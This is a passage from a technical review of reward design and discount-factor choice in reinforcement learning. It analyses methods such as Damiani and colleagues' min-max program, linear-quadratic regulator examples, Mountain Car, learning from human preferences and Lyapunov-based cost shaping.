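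Neither formula includes the training reward, so at a given discount factor the program treats a reward that arrives only at a distant goal as no harder to estimate than one that arrives at every step. A reward can still help by making wrong actions clearly worse. Suppose the reward is compatible and the value of an action falls by h times the square of its distance from the expert's action. The slack then allows an average squared distance of up to (2ε₁ + 2ε₂)/h, so quadrupling h halves the typical deviation. Scaling up all rewards also increases h, so the designer has to limit their size. In the experiments, the reward weights sum to 1.

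This example also shows how pessimistic the worst case is. If N is very large, the slack shrinks in proportion to 1/√M and the typical deviation shrinks in proportion to the square root of the slack, so halving the deviation takes 16 times as many samples. It would take only four times as many in the simple model of the break-even budget, where the variance of the learned parameter was proportional to 1/M.

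Sowerby and colleagues design the reward with a linear program that keeps the intended policy optimal. They use the lower discount factor only in this design step, and the learner keeps the original one. Damiani and colleagues instead give the learner the lower discount factor and accept some bias as a result.

### A discount factor of zero removes the trade-off

At a discount factor of 0, both error terms are zero, even with a single sample, because the Q-function is then the reward itself, which the designer already knows. A program that could look up the best action under a known reward would need no samples.

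Most reinforcement learners, including the REINFORCE algorithm that Damiani and colleagues use in their experiments, learn by trying actions, so they need samples at any discount factor. The error term does not account for the samples needed to find the best action.

This omission matters because of the copying reward, −(a − πE(s))². With a discount factor of 0, its only greedy policy is the expert's own. If this reward is available, the worst-case distance is zero for every budget, so the program could select the same reward for 10 samples as for 10 million.

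This does not require a very large set of available rewards. If the expert's action a is always k times the state s, the copying reward is −a² + 2ksa − k²s². This is a weighted sum of s², a² and sa, the three features that Damiani and colleagues use for the Q-function in their linear-quadratic experiments. If the designer offered the same three features for the reward, the method would amount to imitation, and forward learning could at best recover a policy the designer already had.

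A trade-off between bias and samples therefore arises only if the designer leaves out copying rewards. In the linear-quadratic experiments, the available rewards were mixtures of the true reward and the Q-function of an expert with a chosen goal. When that goal matched the real expert's, the Q-function favoured the expert's own actions, as a copying reward does, and the method selected it with a discount factor of 0. A trade-off appeared only when the goals differed. One reason to leave out copying rewards is that they transfer badly to other environments, but the program has no term for transfer, so the designer has to make that choice.

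### Estimating the expert's Q-function

To obtain Q̂N, Damiani and colleagues use *least-squares temporal differences* (LSTDQ), a method that Lagoudakis and Parr published in 2003. It approximates the Q-function by a weighted sum of features, ψ(s, a)ᵀω. By the Bellman equation, the value of each recorded state and action should equal the reward plus γ times the value of the next state and the expert's action there. Usually no weights satisfy this for all the samples. LSTDQ chooses the weights whose remaining errors are uncorrelated with every feature, which takes one set of linear equations:

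**Aω = b,  where A = Σ ψᵢ(ψᵢ − γψᵢ′)ᵀ and b = Σ ψᵢrᵢ**

Here ψᵢ contains the features of the i-th recorded state and action, and ψᵢ′ contains those of the next state with the expert's action. The reward rᵢ comes from the candidate reward function, so the recordings don't need to include rewards. A new candidate reward changes only b, and a new discount factor changes only A, so the same N samples can be used for every candidate.

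With a single feature that always equals 1, A is N(1 − γ), and the solution is the average reward divided by 1 − γ, which is the value of receiving that average reward forever. An error of 0.01 in the average reward becomes an error in the solution of 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 1 at 0.99, which illustrates why long horizons require more samples.

Demonstrations alone may not be enough. Suppose the expert's action is always −0.5 times the state. The features s², a² and sa then equal s², 0.25s² and −0.5s² in every recording, so the designer cannot tell their effects apart and A has no inverse. But the program needs the values of actions the expert did not take. Damiani and colleagues added random noise to the expert's actions in their linear-quadratic experiments. They also had the expert's exact policy, which the method needs to compute ψᵢ′ and the distances between actions. A designer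 with only recordings would have to estimate that policy first, and the error terms do not cover mistakes in this estimate.

The theory of LSTDQ does not quite support the formula for ε₂ either. Damiani and colleagues cite a bound by Lazaric and colleagues (2012) whose last term grows in proportion to γ/(1 − γ)². Keeping that term the same when the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99 takes 12,100 times as many samples, not the 121 times that the formula implies. Another term, which reflects how badly the features fit the Q-function, does not shrink with more data. The bound also limits only the average error over the states and actions in the expert's data, but the slack of 2ε₁ + 2ε₂ requires a limit on the largest error anywhere. An estimate can be accurate on average for the expert's actions and still be far off for the actions that a bad policy would take.

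### Searching for the reward

To describe the search, let f be the distance between the policies. Let g be a function of the reward weights, the discount factor and the policy that is zero or negative exactly when the condition on the policy holds. Damiani and colleagues alternate between finding the worst policy and improving the reward:

1. Start with some reward weights θ and a discount factor γ.
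2. Estimate the expert's Q-function for this reward and discount factor with LSTDQ.
3. Among the policies that meet the condition, find the parameters η of the one farthest from the expert.
4. Work out how this worst policy would move if θ changed slightly. It normally lies on the boundary of the condition, where g = 0, and has to stay there. This gives dη/dθ = −(∂g/∂θ)/(∂g/∂η), and the same formula holds for γ.
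5. Multiply the result by ∂f/∂η to find how the worst distance would change. Adjust θ and γ a little in the direction that reduces it, keeping γ at least 0 and below 1.
6. Return to step 2 until the changes become negligible.

The derivative in step 4 is called an *implicit gradient* because it comes from the equation g = 0 without an explicit formula for the worst policy. It avoids repeating the search in step 3 for every small change in the reward.

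The formula is exact for a policy with one parameter, as in the linear-quadratic experiments. With several parameters, the single equation g = 0 cannot determine how each one moves. Damiani and colleagues divide component by component, as if each parameter alone had to bring g back to zero. With ten parameters, this makes the gradient ten times too long. The direction is still correct if step 3 found an exact maximum on the boundary, because ∂f/∂η is then the same multiple of ∂g/∂η for every parameter, and a smaller step size compensates for the length. If step 3 stopped early, the direction can also be wrong, especially when one of the divisors is close to zero.

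Step 3 is harder to repair. The farthest policy usually lies at the edge of the permitted set, and there can be several local maxima. In a simple case where the policy has one parameter, there are only two candidates, one that reacts too strongly and one that reacts too weakly, and a program can check both. With many parameters, checking every local maximum may be impractical. If the search stops at one that isn't the highest, it underestimates the worst case and makes a risky reward look safe.

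Damiani and colleagues acknowledge that problems of this kind can be extremely hard. They rely on a 2020 result by Razaviyayn and colleagues, which allows an approximate answer in step 3 as long as it is almost as far from the expert as the true maximum. Even then, the result guarantees only a reward that small changes would not improve much. A quite different reward could be better.

### Later work

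Later research has mostly addressed other parts of the problem. Metelli, one of the method's four inventors, surveys three of his own papers in *Recent Advancements in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but not the one that introduced the method in 2022.

The closest later approach starts from a known true reward instead of an expert. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, combine the true reward with a designer's hints, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal, and look for the training reward and discount factor that maximise

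**J(policy learned from r and γ) − λγ**

J is the policy's return under the true reward, and λ is a positive number that penalises long horizons. The penalty favours rewards that lead to good policies even when the learner looks only a short way ahead. The method can reduce a misleading hint's weight to zero. It also uses implicit gradients, but it trains a learner during the search and evaluates the resulting policy directly, so it avoids the errors that come from replacing the optimal Q-function with the expert's. However, it uses many of the samples that Damiani and colleagues wanted to save. The formula contains no sample budget, the method assumes that the learner converges, and the designer has to choose λ.

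Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, give a method for choosing the set of candidate rewards, which Damiani and colleagues leave to the designer. A larger set is more likely to contain a good reward but also more likely to overfit when demonstrations are scarce, so they choose the set that minimises the sum of an estimation error and a penalty for complexity. This penalty would not prevent the method of Damiani and colleagues from selecting a copying reward, because a very simple set can contain one.

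*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) infers a reward shared by several experts and a discount factor for each expert. These discount factors describe how far ahead the experts planned, whereas Damiani and colleagues choose a discount factor to suit the learner.

The most recent of these papers, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), addresses transfer to other environments, which the min-max program leaves out. Its method starts with an initial round of expert demonstrations in all the environments, then repeatedly picks the most informative environment for the next demonstration. This took substantially fewer demonstrations than choosing environments passively. The inferred reward works in new environments, though with a bias from aspects of the reward that the demonstrations did not reveal. The method reduces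 the number of expert samples needed, not the number of forward samples, and the study covers only finite sets of environments with individually listed states and rewards that are weighted sums of features.

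## What happens in linear-quadratic control?

Damiani and colleagues first tried their method on the *linear-quadratic regulator*, a standard problem in control theory. The learner has to hold a system near a target state without using much effort. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the reward is minus a quadratic cost:

**s′ = As + Ba + noise,  reward = −qs² − ra²**

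The target is s = 0, and q and r are positive weights on distance and effort. The best action is always proportional to the state, a = ks, so learning a policy means finding the number k, called the *gain*. In larger problems s and a are lists of numbers, and A, B and k are matrices.

### A test problem with exact answers

If A and B are known, the *Riccati equation* gives the best gain, so an experimenter can measure exactly how far a learner falls short of the optimum. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, recommends the regulator as a baseline for this reason, and because a method that fails on such a simple problem probably has a flaw. Recht also notes that engineers usually have to accept the dynamics they are given but can choose the cost function, so they should prefer costs that make the problem easy to solve.

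*Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard, 2024) reviews guarantees on how many trials policy-gradient methods need to come within ε of the lowest cost. The first analysis required a number proportional to about 1/ε⁴, and a later one reduced this to 1/ε². The paper's own algorithm, which resembles REINFORCE, needs about 1/ε. Earlier methods reached that rate only if they could test two policies from exactly the same starting state, which is rarely possible outside a simulator. A rate of 1/ε means that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/M, as the simple break-even model assumes. The paper's guarantee requires a first policy that already stabilises the system and a discount factor close to 1.

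Policy gradients nevertheless need many samples to solve this problem. A model-based method instead estimates A and B from data and puts the estimates into the Riccati equation. Recht compared the two on a simulated mass that a controller pushes towards a target. The model-based method found a nearly optimal controller from a single run of ten steps, while policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples. Tu and Recht (2019), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that such a gap exists for a family of regulators with no penalty on effort, and that it grows with the number of state and action variables.

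REINFORCE is also sensitive to changes in the reward that don't change the best policy. In Recht's example, subtracting one million from rewards between 0 and 1 keeps the ranking of policies the same but makes learning take about a million times longer. This happens because the constant is far larger than the differences in reward between good and bad actions. Subtracting a baseline removes much of this problem, and Recht could not get policy gradient to converge on the simulated mass without one.

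### A worked example

An invented example with one state variable and no noise shows what a tuned reward can do here. The dynamics are s′ = s + a, the true reward is −s² − a², and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The total discounted cost of the best policy from state s is Ps², and the Riccati equation reduces to

**P = 1 + γP/(1 + γP),  best gain = −γP/(1 + γP)**

The solution is P = 1.588, with a gain of −0.588. From s = 1 the best action is therefore −0.588, which moves the state to 0.412. The optimal Q-function is

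**Q\*(s, a) = −s² − a² − 0.9 × 1.588 × (s + a)² = −2.43s² − 2.86sa − 2.43a²**

For a given s, this is highest at a = −2.86s/(2 × 2.43) = −0.588s. As in the four-state corridor, Q\* with a discount factor of 0 therefore has the same best policy as the true reward at its full horizon. Changing just one of the two does not work:

| Training reward | Discount factor | Best gain | True cost from s = 1 |
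|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.9 | −0.588 | 1.588 |
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Q\* | 0 | −0.588 | 1.588 |
| Q\* | 0.9 | −0.750 | 1.656 |

With the true reward and no foresight, the learner never acts, because the reward penalizes effort immediately and the benefit comes later. With Q\* and a discount factor of 0.9, it reacts too strongly.

### When the dynamics change

Suppose the designer computes Q\* in this system, but the learner acts in a slightly different one, s′ = 0.85s + a. This system drifts back towards the target by itself, so the best gain is weaker, at −0.474. Training on the old Q\* with a discount factor of 0 still leads to a gain of −0.588. More training would not correct this, because the learner considers only the immediate reward, which does not depend on where the action leads. From s = 1, the true cost is 1.435, which is 2.2% above the optimal 1.403.

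The two gains differ by b = 0.114, so b² = 0.0130. If the variance constants are v₀ = 10 for the true reward and v₁ = 1 for the old Q\* (both invented), the break-even budget is (10 − 1)/0.0130, or about 690 samples. Below that, the slightly wrong reward is better to train on. This calculation measures loss as squared error in the gain. The actual rise in cost is about 2.4 times as large, but near the optimum roughly the same factor applies to the loss from variance, so it cancels.

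Multiplying the state by 0.85 is a mild change, and it makes the task easier. Other changes can do much more damage:

| New dynamics | Best gain | Lowest cost from s = 1 | Cost with the old Q\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85s + a | −0.474 | 1.403 | 1.435 |
| 1.15s + a | −0.714 | 1.821 | 1.880 |
| 1.5s + a | −1.047 | 2.571 | 5.340 |
| 1.7s + a | −1.255 | 3.133 | Infinite |

In the third system, the old reward more than doubles the cost, and with the same variance constants the break-even budget falls to about 43 samples. In the last system, the old gain lets the state grow by 11% per step. The squared state then grows faster than the discount factor shrinks it, so the total cost is infinite. The break-even formula does not apply here because it relies on the loss rising smoothly with the error in the gain.

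### How the program chose a reward

The regulator in Damiani and colleagues' experiments also had one state variable, the true reward −s² − a² and a discount factor of 0.9. They recorded the expert for five steps from each of 40 random starting states between −1 and 1, which gave N = 200 samples. The noise in the expert's actions had a standard deviation of 0.05. The min-max program could mix the true reward with the Q-function of an expert whose target state was s̄.

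When s̄ was 0, the real expert's target, the program selected the Q-function with a discount factor of 0. When s̄ was 0.4, it selected the true reward with a discount factor of 0.9. Damiani and colleagues interpret this switch as the intended trade-off, in which the program selects the true reward despite its longer horizon once the Q-function is biased enough.

The reason for the switch is less clear than this suggests. If the learner trains on the shifted Q-function with a discount factor of 0, its ideal action differs from the expert's by the same constant in every state (0.235 in the worked example, for a target of 0.4). But the program considers only policies of the form a = ηs, which have no constant term. The shift favours a weaker reaction to states on one side of zero and a stronger reaction to states on the other, and these effects cancel if the states are evenly balanced around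 zero. An exact calculation would then choose a discount factor of 0 however far the target moved. The switch presumably came from chance imbalances in the 200 states and from the estimate of the Q-function, which uses only the features s², a² and sa, even though a shifted Q-function also contains linear terms in s and a.

Damiani and colleagues report c₁ = 0.01, but the error term containing c₁ is zero when M is infinite, so the slack in the program came entirely from N = 200 and the constant c₂. If c₂ was also 0.01, the slack was as small as it would be with a constant of 1 and two million samples. In the worked example, even this slack would allow any gain between about −0.46 and −0.71 for the true reward.

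### How fast the learner found the gain

Damiani and colleagues then trained REINFORCE on the two rewards, the Q-function for s̄ = 0 and the true reward, with up to 1,000 samples and ten runs each. In the original environment, both led to the optimal gain, and the Q-function needed fewer samples. They repeated the test after multiplying the system's own dynamics by 0.85. With few samples, the learner performed better using the Q-function from the original environment. With more samples, the learner using the true reward reached the correct gain, while the one using the Q-function remained biased. This is the predicted break-even pattern, although Damiani and colleagues do not state the budget at which the true reward became better.

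In their conference slides, Damiani and colleagues present the result in the changed environment as a "tunable" trade-off between bias and sample efficiency. But the program had chosen this reward for the original environment and an infinite M, with no information about the new dynamics or the 1,000 samples. None of the regulator experiments tests whether the program, given different forward budgets, picks a suitable reward for each.

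Another experiment varied the length of each trial. The learner estimated its policy gradient from 20 random starting states, using one-step trials with the Q-function and trials of 2, 6 or 10 steps with the true reward. It approached the optimal gain much faster with the Q-function. Part of the advantage is that one-step trials use fewer samples per update. If each starting state gives one trial, 5,000 samples allow 250 updates with one-step trials but only 25 with ten-step trials.

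The two-step trials leave out all later costs, which introduces a separate bias, so they don't test the true reward fairly. In the worked example, a learner that minimised cost over only two steps would choose a gain of −0.466, and its cost would be 3.1% above the minimum. Minimising over six steps gives −0.588, which matches the full-horizon gain to three decimals, because a well-controlled state shrinks by more than half at each step. Going from six steps to ten would use more samples per update and barely reduce the bias.

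### Would copying the expert have been enough?

Damiani and colleagues did not compare their reward with direct imitation. Their method already requires the expert's policy, which in a one-dimensional regulator is a single number. A designer could give the learner this gain, −0.588, without any forward learning. It is optimal in the original environment, and in the changed environment it is the same policy that the old Q-function leads to after unlimited training.

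Direct copying has the same bias as the Q-function and no estimation error from forward samples, so it is at least as good at every budget in the worked example. The true reward does better than copying only above 10/0.0130, or about 770 samples. A learner could also start from the expert's gain and improve it with the true reward, which would probably have done better than using either reward alone.

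A model-based method would have been even harder to beat. A one-dimensional system has only two unknown coefficients, and the 200 recorded steps, with noise in the actions, are enough to estimate both. Since the true reward was one of the two candidates, the designer could then have solved the Riccati equation directly. In the changed environment, a few new steps would be enough to update the estimate unless the noise was large. Tu and Recht also show that fitting a model takes fewer samples than least-squares temporal differences when evaluating a known policy. Damiani and colleagues use a version of least-squares temporal differences for this task.

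So the experiments support only the claim that a particular policy-gradient learner can do better for a while with a slightly wrong reward. They do not show that the min-max program can find a useful reward when nobody supplies one, because one of the candidates already encoded the expert's gain. The comparison also changed the reward and the discount factor together, so it cannot separate their effects. The table for the worked example suggests that neither change would have helped alone. Because the comparison used a single state variable, it provides little evidence about systems in which a gain has hundreds of entries and many of the possible errors make the system unstable.

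### Changing the cost to suit a wrong model

Control engineers have a related reason to use a cost other than the true one. Their controllers often plan with a model that is wrong, and a suitably altered cost can compensate. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under certain conditions a planner with the wrong model still finds the best policy if it uses

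**altered cost = Q\*(s, a) − γV\*(ŝ′)**

where ŝ′ is the next state that the model predicts. Both functions here measure costs in the real system, so lower is better. The planner adds the discounted future cost γV\*(ŝ′) to each step's cost. The two terms cancel and leave Q\*, whatever the model predicts. In the worked example, suppose the real system is 0.85s + a but the planner believes it is s + a. The altered cost is then 0.65s² − 0.38sa + a², and the planner arrives at the correct gain of −0.474 without correcting its model.

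Gros and Zanon also show how this can fail. In their example, the real system's next state is s + a, the cost is s² + 2a² and there is no discounting, so the best gain is −0.5. The model instead predicts a next state of 2s + a. Under this model, a gain of −0.5 would make the state grow by half at every step, so a standard solver rejects it and returns −4/3. That gain is stable on the real system, but its cost is about 2.6 times the optimum.

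To avoid computing Q\* first, Gros and Zanon give the planner an adjustable cost and tune it with reinforcement learning. In one simulated task with two state variables, tuning the planner without changing its model improved performance, but not as much as tuning both. *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (2022) points to a likely reason: a suitable cost exists for any model, but it may not be among the limited set of costs a designer can adjust. However, *Learning-based MPC from Big Data Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the most accurate model does not always give the best control.

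### Tuning the cost on a real robot

Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, tested an altered cost on a robot arm that balances a pole. They scored every trial with the fixed true cost, but computed the controller by solving the Riccati equation with a separate set of weights that they could change. This is the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, except that testing each candidate took a two-minute experiment on a physical robot. To limit the number of trials, they fitted a statistical model to the results so far and picked each new candidate they expected to reveal most about the best weights.

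They first adjusted two weights, the penalties on the speed of the pole and the speed of the robot's hand. After five initial trials and 20 more, the average true cost had fallen about 32%, from 1.12 to 0.76, even though the controller already used the best linear model available. The true cost gives the pole's speed a weight of 100 and the hand's speed a weight of 200, but the best weights for designing the controller were 0.5 and 140.

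The benefit was greater when the model was poor. Marco and colleagues replaced the pole with one twice as long but kept the old model. The controller designed with the true cost made the system unstable, while the one designed with tuned weights balanced the pole with an average cost of 0.059. Tuning four weights instead of two lowered the average cost to 0.040 after 46 trials.

This is better evidence for changing the cost than the one-dimensional simulations provide, because the search used a small number of real trials and measured success by the true cost. But the changed cost helped for a different reason. The true cost failed because the model was wrong, and more trials with the same model and weights would not have helped. Marco and colleagues also did not test the obvious alternative of measuring the longer pole and updating the model.

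*Goal-Driven Dynamics Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (2017) uses a simulated car to compare tuning the cost with tuning the model. Tuning the cost worked better when the controller had the exact linearised dynamics around the goal, because there were fewer parameters to learn.

### Looking one step ahead or as far as possible

Damiani and colleagues report discount factors of 0 and 0.9, the extremes of the useful range, for the two ends of their experiment. Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2023), in *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems*, give a theoretical reason to expect extremes in the regulator. Their controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead with an estimated model and uses an estimated value function for everything after that. The longer the plan, the more the controller depends on the model and the less it depends on the value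 function.

The upper bound on the loss is lowest at a planning horizon of one step if the error in the value function is small enough compared with the error in the model, and at an infinite horizon otherwise. A one-step plan with a good value function amounts to maximising an estimate of Q\*, so it corresponds to training on Q\* with a discount factor of 0.

Shi and colleagues checked this with 25 controllers for random systems with ten state variables. Most did best at one of the extremes. A few did best at an intermediate horizon, such as two or three steps, but in the two cases they show, the advantage over a long horizon was small.

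If the controller has no value function and ignores costs beyond its horizon, the bound is always best at the longest horizon. A controller that planned only one step ahead would never act, like the learner with the true reward and a discount factor of 0 in the worked example. In the random environments of Jiang and colleagues, intermediate discount factors did best even though the planner also ignored everything beyond its horizon. Immediate rewards in those environments gave some information about which action was better. In the regulator, the immediate reward is always highest for doing nothing, so a short horizon is useful only if the reward already includes an estimate of later costs.

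## What happens in Mountain Car and other benchmark control tasks?

Damiani and colleagues used Mountain Car for their last experiment. In this task, the learner gets only penalties until the car first reaches the top. An easier reward should therefore help more here than in the regulator, where the true reward gives feedback at every step.

### Copying a flawed driver

Their two rewards for a push a in state s were

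**true reward = 200 at the goal − a²,  copying reward = −(a − π̃(s))²**

where π̃ is a driver they made by perturbing the parameters of the optimal policy. They trained REINFORCE on each reward, with five runs and up to 50,000 samples. That is about 50 attempts if each one runs to Gymnasium's limit of 999 steps.

The reward for reaching the goal is twice as large as in Gymnasium's version, but the penalty for pushing is ten times as large. If forces again range from −1 to 1, a 100-step climb at full force earns a net 100 points. The climb's discounted return is positive only when the discount factor is above about 0.988, whereas the copying reward works with a discount factor of 0.

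Damiani and colleagues report that, as they expected, the copying reward is easy to learn from but leads to a suboptimal policy, while the true reward leads to the optimal policy but needs a long horizon. In their conference slides, they conclude that the copying reward is preferable when the sample budget is small. They don't report the break-even budget, which would depend on how strongly they perturbed the optimal policy, and they don't report that either.

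Damiani and colleagues built the copying reward by hand from an optimal policy they already had, so the experiment does not test the min-max program. They say that their program would prefer this reward for small budgets, but they do not report running the program on Mountain Car. As with the regulator, they did not try starting the learner from the recorded policy, here π̃, and improving that policy with the true reward.

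### Learning how far to trust a hint

Gupta and colleagues also used Mountain Car to test their method for combining the true reward with a designer's hints. The method's inner level trains a policy on the current mixture of rewards, and its outer level adjusts the mixture and the discount factor.

Like the min-max program, the outer level uses an implicit gradient, but it starts from a different equation. When training has converged, the average policy-gradient update is zero. If the mixture changes, the policy has to move to a new point where the update is zero again, which gives

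**change in policy per change in mixture = −H⁻¹A**

H measures how the update changes with the policy's parameters, and A measures how it changes with the mixture weights. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the true return gives the direction to move the weights. Inverting H exactly would take too much computation for a large neural network, so Gupta and colleagues approximate the inverse. They also start each new round of training from the previous policy.

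They compared this method with adding the hint to the true reward and using the hint as a potential. In Mountain Car, one hint rewarded pushes that add energy to the car's swing, and the other rewarded speed. In CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, the hints rewarded agreement with a good or a bad policy.

| Method | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | Mountain Car, energy hint | Mountain Car, speed hint |
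|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Hint added | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Hint as potential | 9 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

In CartPole, the potential did badly with the good hint and perfectly with the bad one. Gupta and colleagues prove that an ordinary potential does not change the average policy-gradient update, although it can make the update noisier. But these hints depended on the action. After the extra rewards cancel, the learner is left with minus the hint for the action it just took, so it loses reward whenever it follows the hint.

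The table shows that the two-level method can learn despite bad hints, but not that a tuned reward beats the true one, because the main comparison does not include a learner trained on the true reward alone. With good hints, simply adding the hint to the true reward worked as well or slightly better. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the true reward was for forward movement and the hint was a penalty for effort. When Gupta and colleagues quadrupled the penalty, the learner that simply added it stopped making progress, while the two-level method still learned.

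Several later methods keep the two levels but change what the outer level does. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores policies in separate validation environments to find a reward that generalises. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control* starts from an engineer's imperfect reward for walking and limits how far the learned reward can move from it.

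A language model can also write candidate rewards as code. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) does this and writes its own tests for choosing among the candidates. Its rewards clearly beat the original in a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, but not consistently for a simulated humanoid.

### Rewards fitted to human preferences

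In some older experiments, learned rewards beat the true reward even though nobody had designed them to. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train learners on tasks where people can judge performance but can't easily write down a reward. To measure success, they used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games with known rewards, and hid those rewards from the learner.

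People watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and chose the better one. A neural network then fitted a reward r̂ to these choices, assuming that

**probability of preferring clip 1 = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]**

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two clips. A difference of 1 between the sums, for example, means that people prefer the better clip about 73% of the time. The learner trained on r̂ while people continued to label new clips. In other runs a program made the choices, always picking the clip with the higher true reward.

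With 700 labels, the fitted reward nearly matched the true reward on all the robot tasks. With 1,400 labels from the program, it did slightly better than the true reward, even though those labels contained no information beyond it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fitted reward was "slightly better shaped" because it gave positive values to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward. This is plausible because a label doesn't show which moment in a clip earned the reward, so the network can spread the credit over earlier steps.

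Part of the small advantage may come from better exploration. Christiano and colleagues gave the learners with the fitted reward an extra bonus for keeping their actions random, to help them cope with a reward that kept changing. They describe this bonus only for those learners.

Human labels sometimes added knowledge that the true reward lacked. For Ant, a four-legged robot, people were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their labels worked much better than the program's. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

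On most of the Atari games, the fitted reward did no better than the true reward, even with 5,500 human labels. The exception was Enduro, a driving game where the player has to pass other cars. A learner that acts at random rarely passes one, so it rarely earns anything. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the learner trained on their reward beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's score. But this advantage depended on the algorithm, since DQN had achieved comparable results from the score alone.

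People also had to keep supplying labels throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the learner in Pong sometimes avoided losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) later reported superhuman scores in two of nine games without using the games' rewards, but also reported cases where the learner exploited errors in the fitted reward.

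### Recent learned rewards

Newer experiments give mixed results. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used ratings from 50 people who watched a learner play three visual games. People's standards drift as the learner improves, so Ji and Chen compared ratings only within five-second windows, each containing ten ratings and therefore 45 pairs. They fitted a reward model to each person's ratings and combined the models by voting. In the more complex games, the resulting reward beat a dense reward designed by experts. However, the experts' reward was also a substitute meant to make learning easier, so this result doesn't show a learned reward beating the true reward. In two of the games, the ratings also took ten minutes per person, or more than eight hours in total per game.

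*RoboReward* (2026) learned a reward by fitting a vision-language model to videos of simulated robot tasks, but this reward did not beat the true one, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure. Models that predicted how much progress the robot had made were nearly as good for training as the true reward, while a model that predicted only success or failure was much worse.

A learned reward can also teach the wrong behaviour. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a robot policy on a drawer task with a distractor, using either a learned visual reward or rewards computed by the simulator. The learned reward raised the rate of wrong-object failures by 5.3 percentage points more than a simulator reward for partial completion did.

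*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) shows how the result can depend on both the number of labels and how hard the system optimises. Its planner averages many candidate action sequences and gives more weight to those that score well on a reward fitted to preferences. If d is the distance this weighting moves the plan from a plain average, the change in true return is roughly

**ad − bd²**

where a and b depend on the task. For two walking robots, the gain peaked at d = 1.2 and d = 1.0, so on this curve it would be gone at 2.4 and 2.0. In a drawer task, a was negative until the reward had about 1,200 labels, which means that even a little optimisation made the result worse. In a task where the robot slides a plate, 2,000 labels were still too few. A small sample budget in forward learning is no reason to use such a reward, because the shortage is in the data behind the reward.

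### Rewards from control theory

A reward can also encode knowledge of a robot's dynamics. A *control Lyapunov function* W(s) acts like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and in every other state some action reduces it. A policy that reduces W at every step brings the system to the target, so the learner can judge each action by looking one step ahead.

Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, add the change in W to the usual cost:

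**new cost = W(s′) − W(s) + usual cost**

This looks like potential-based shaping, but W(s′) isn't multiplied by the discount factor. The best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only when the discount factor is 1. At lower values, the new cost is equivalent to the method of Cheng and colleagues for an undiscounted task, with −W as the guess at future reward.

The regulator s′ = s + a shows why an approximate W can be enough. With a cost of s² + a² and no discounting, the best gain is −0.618. A learner with a discount factor of 0 would never act without W. With W = s², it chooses a gain of −0.5, and its long-run cost is 3% above the minimum. With W = 5s², it chooses −0.833, and its long-run cost is 8% above the minimum.

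Westenbroek and colleagues prove that, with the usual cost, the best policy stabilises the system if the effective horizon is longer than the ratio of the lowest long-run cost to the current state's cost. If that ratio is 20, this condition requires a discount factor above 0.95. With the new cost, any discount factor is enough if there is always an action that reduces W by at least the usual cost of that step. The proof also covers policies that are somewhat worse than optimal.

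They compared the two costs in simulation using soft actor-critic. The numbers show how much training each cost needed to reach a similar level of performance or, for the pendulum, a first stabilising policy:

| Simulated task | With W | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot tracking a set speed | 2,000 steps | 24,000 steps |
| Four-legged robot with an unknown load | 22,000 steps | 48,000 steps |
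| Two-legged robot with doubled masses | 40,000 steps | Not reached in 1.2 million |
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 5 rounds | 92 rounds |
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 198 rounds | 389 rounds |

Westenbroek and colleagues tried a range of discount factors for both costs and kept the best one for each, so the comparison was fairer to the usual cost than in Mountain Car. For the robot with the unknown load, they list 0.99 as the best discount factor for both costs, so the saving in that task did not come from a shorter horizon.

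The gain was smaller for the weak pendulum because W was a worse guess. Westenbroek and colleagues designed it as if the motor could swing the pendulum straight up, but a weak motor has to swing it back and forth first, much like the car in the valley.

They also trained real robots with a discount factor of 0. A four-legged robot learned to track speeds much more accurately in five minutes of driving. In another test, it carried a load equal to a third of its weight, and one minute of data cut its tracking error to about a third of its earlier level. A real cart learned to swing up a pole after one ten-second run, and a second run made it reliable.

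The cart's W came from a learner's value function after 18,600 seconds of simulated training with a discount factor of 0.999. Most of the samples therefore came from simulation, where they are easy to collect, and training on the real cart needed only a few. In a simulated version of this test, Westenbroek and colleagues tripled the cart's weight and friction and made the pole 25% longer and heavier. Training with W then reached a higher return, measured by the original reward, than continuing to train with the original reward. When they instead halved the pole's length and mass, the method failed.

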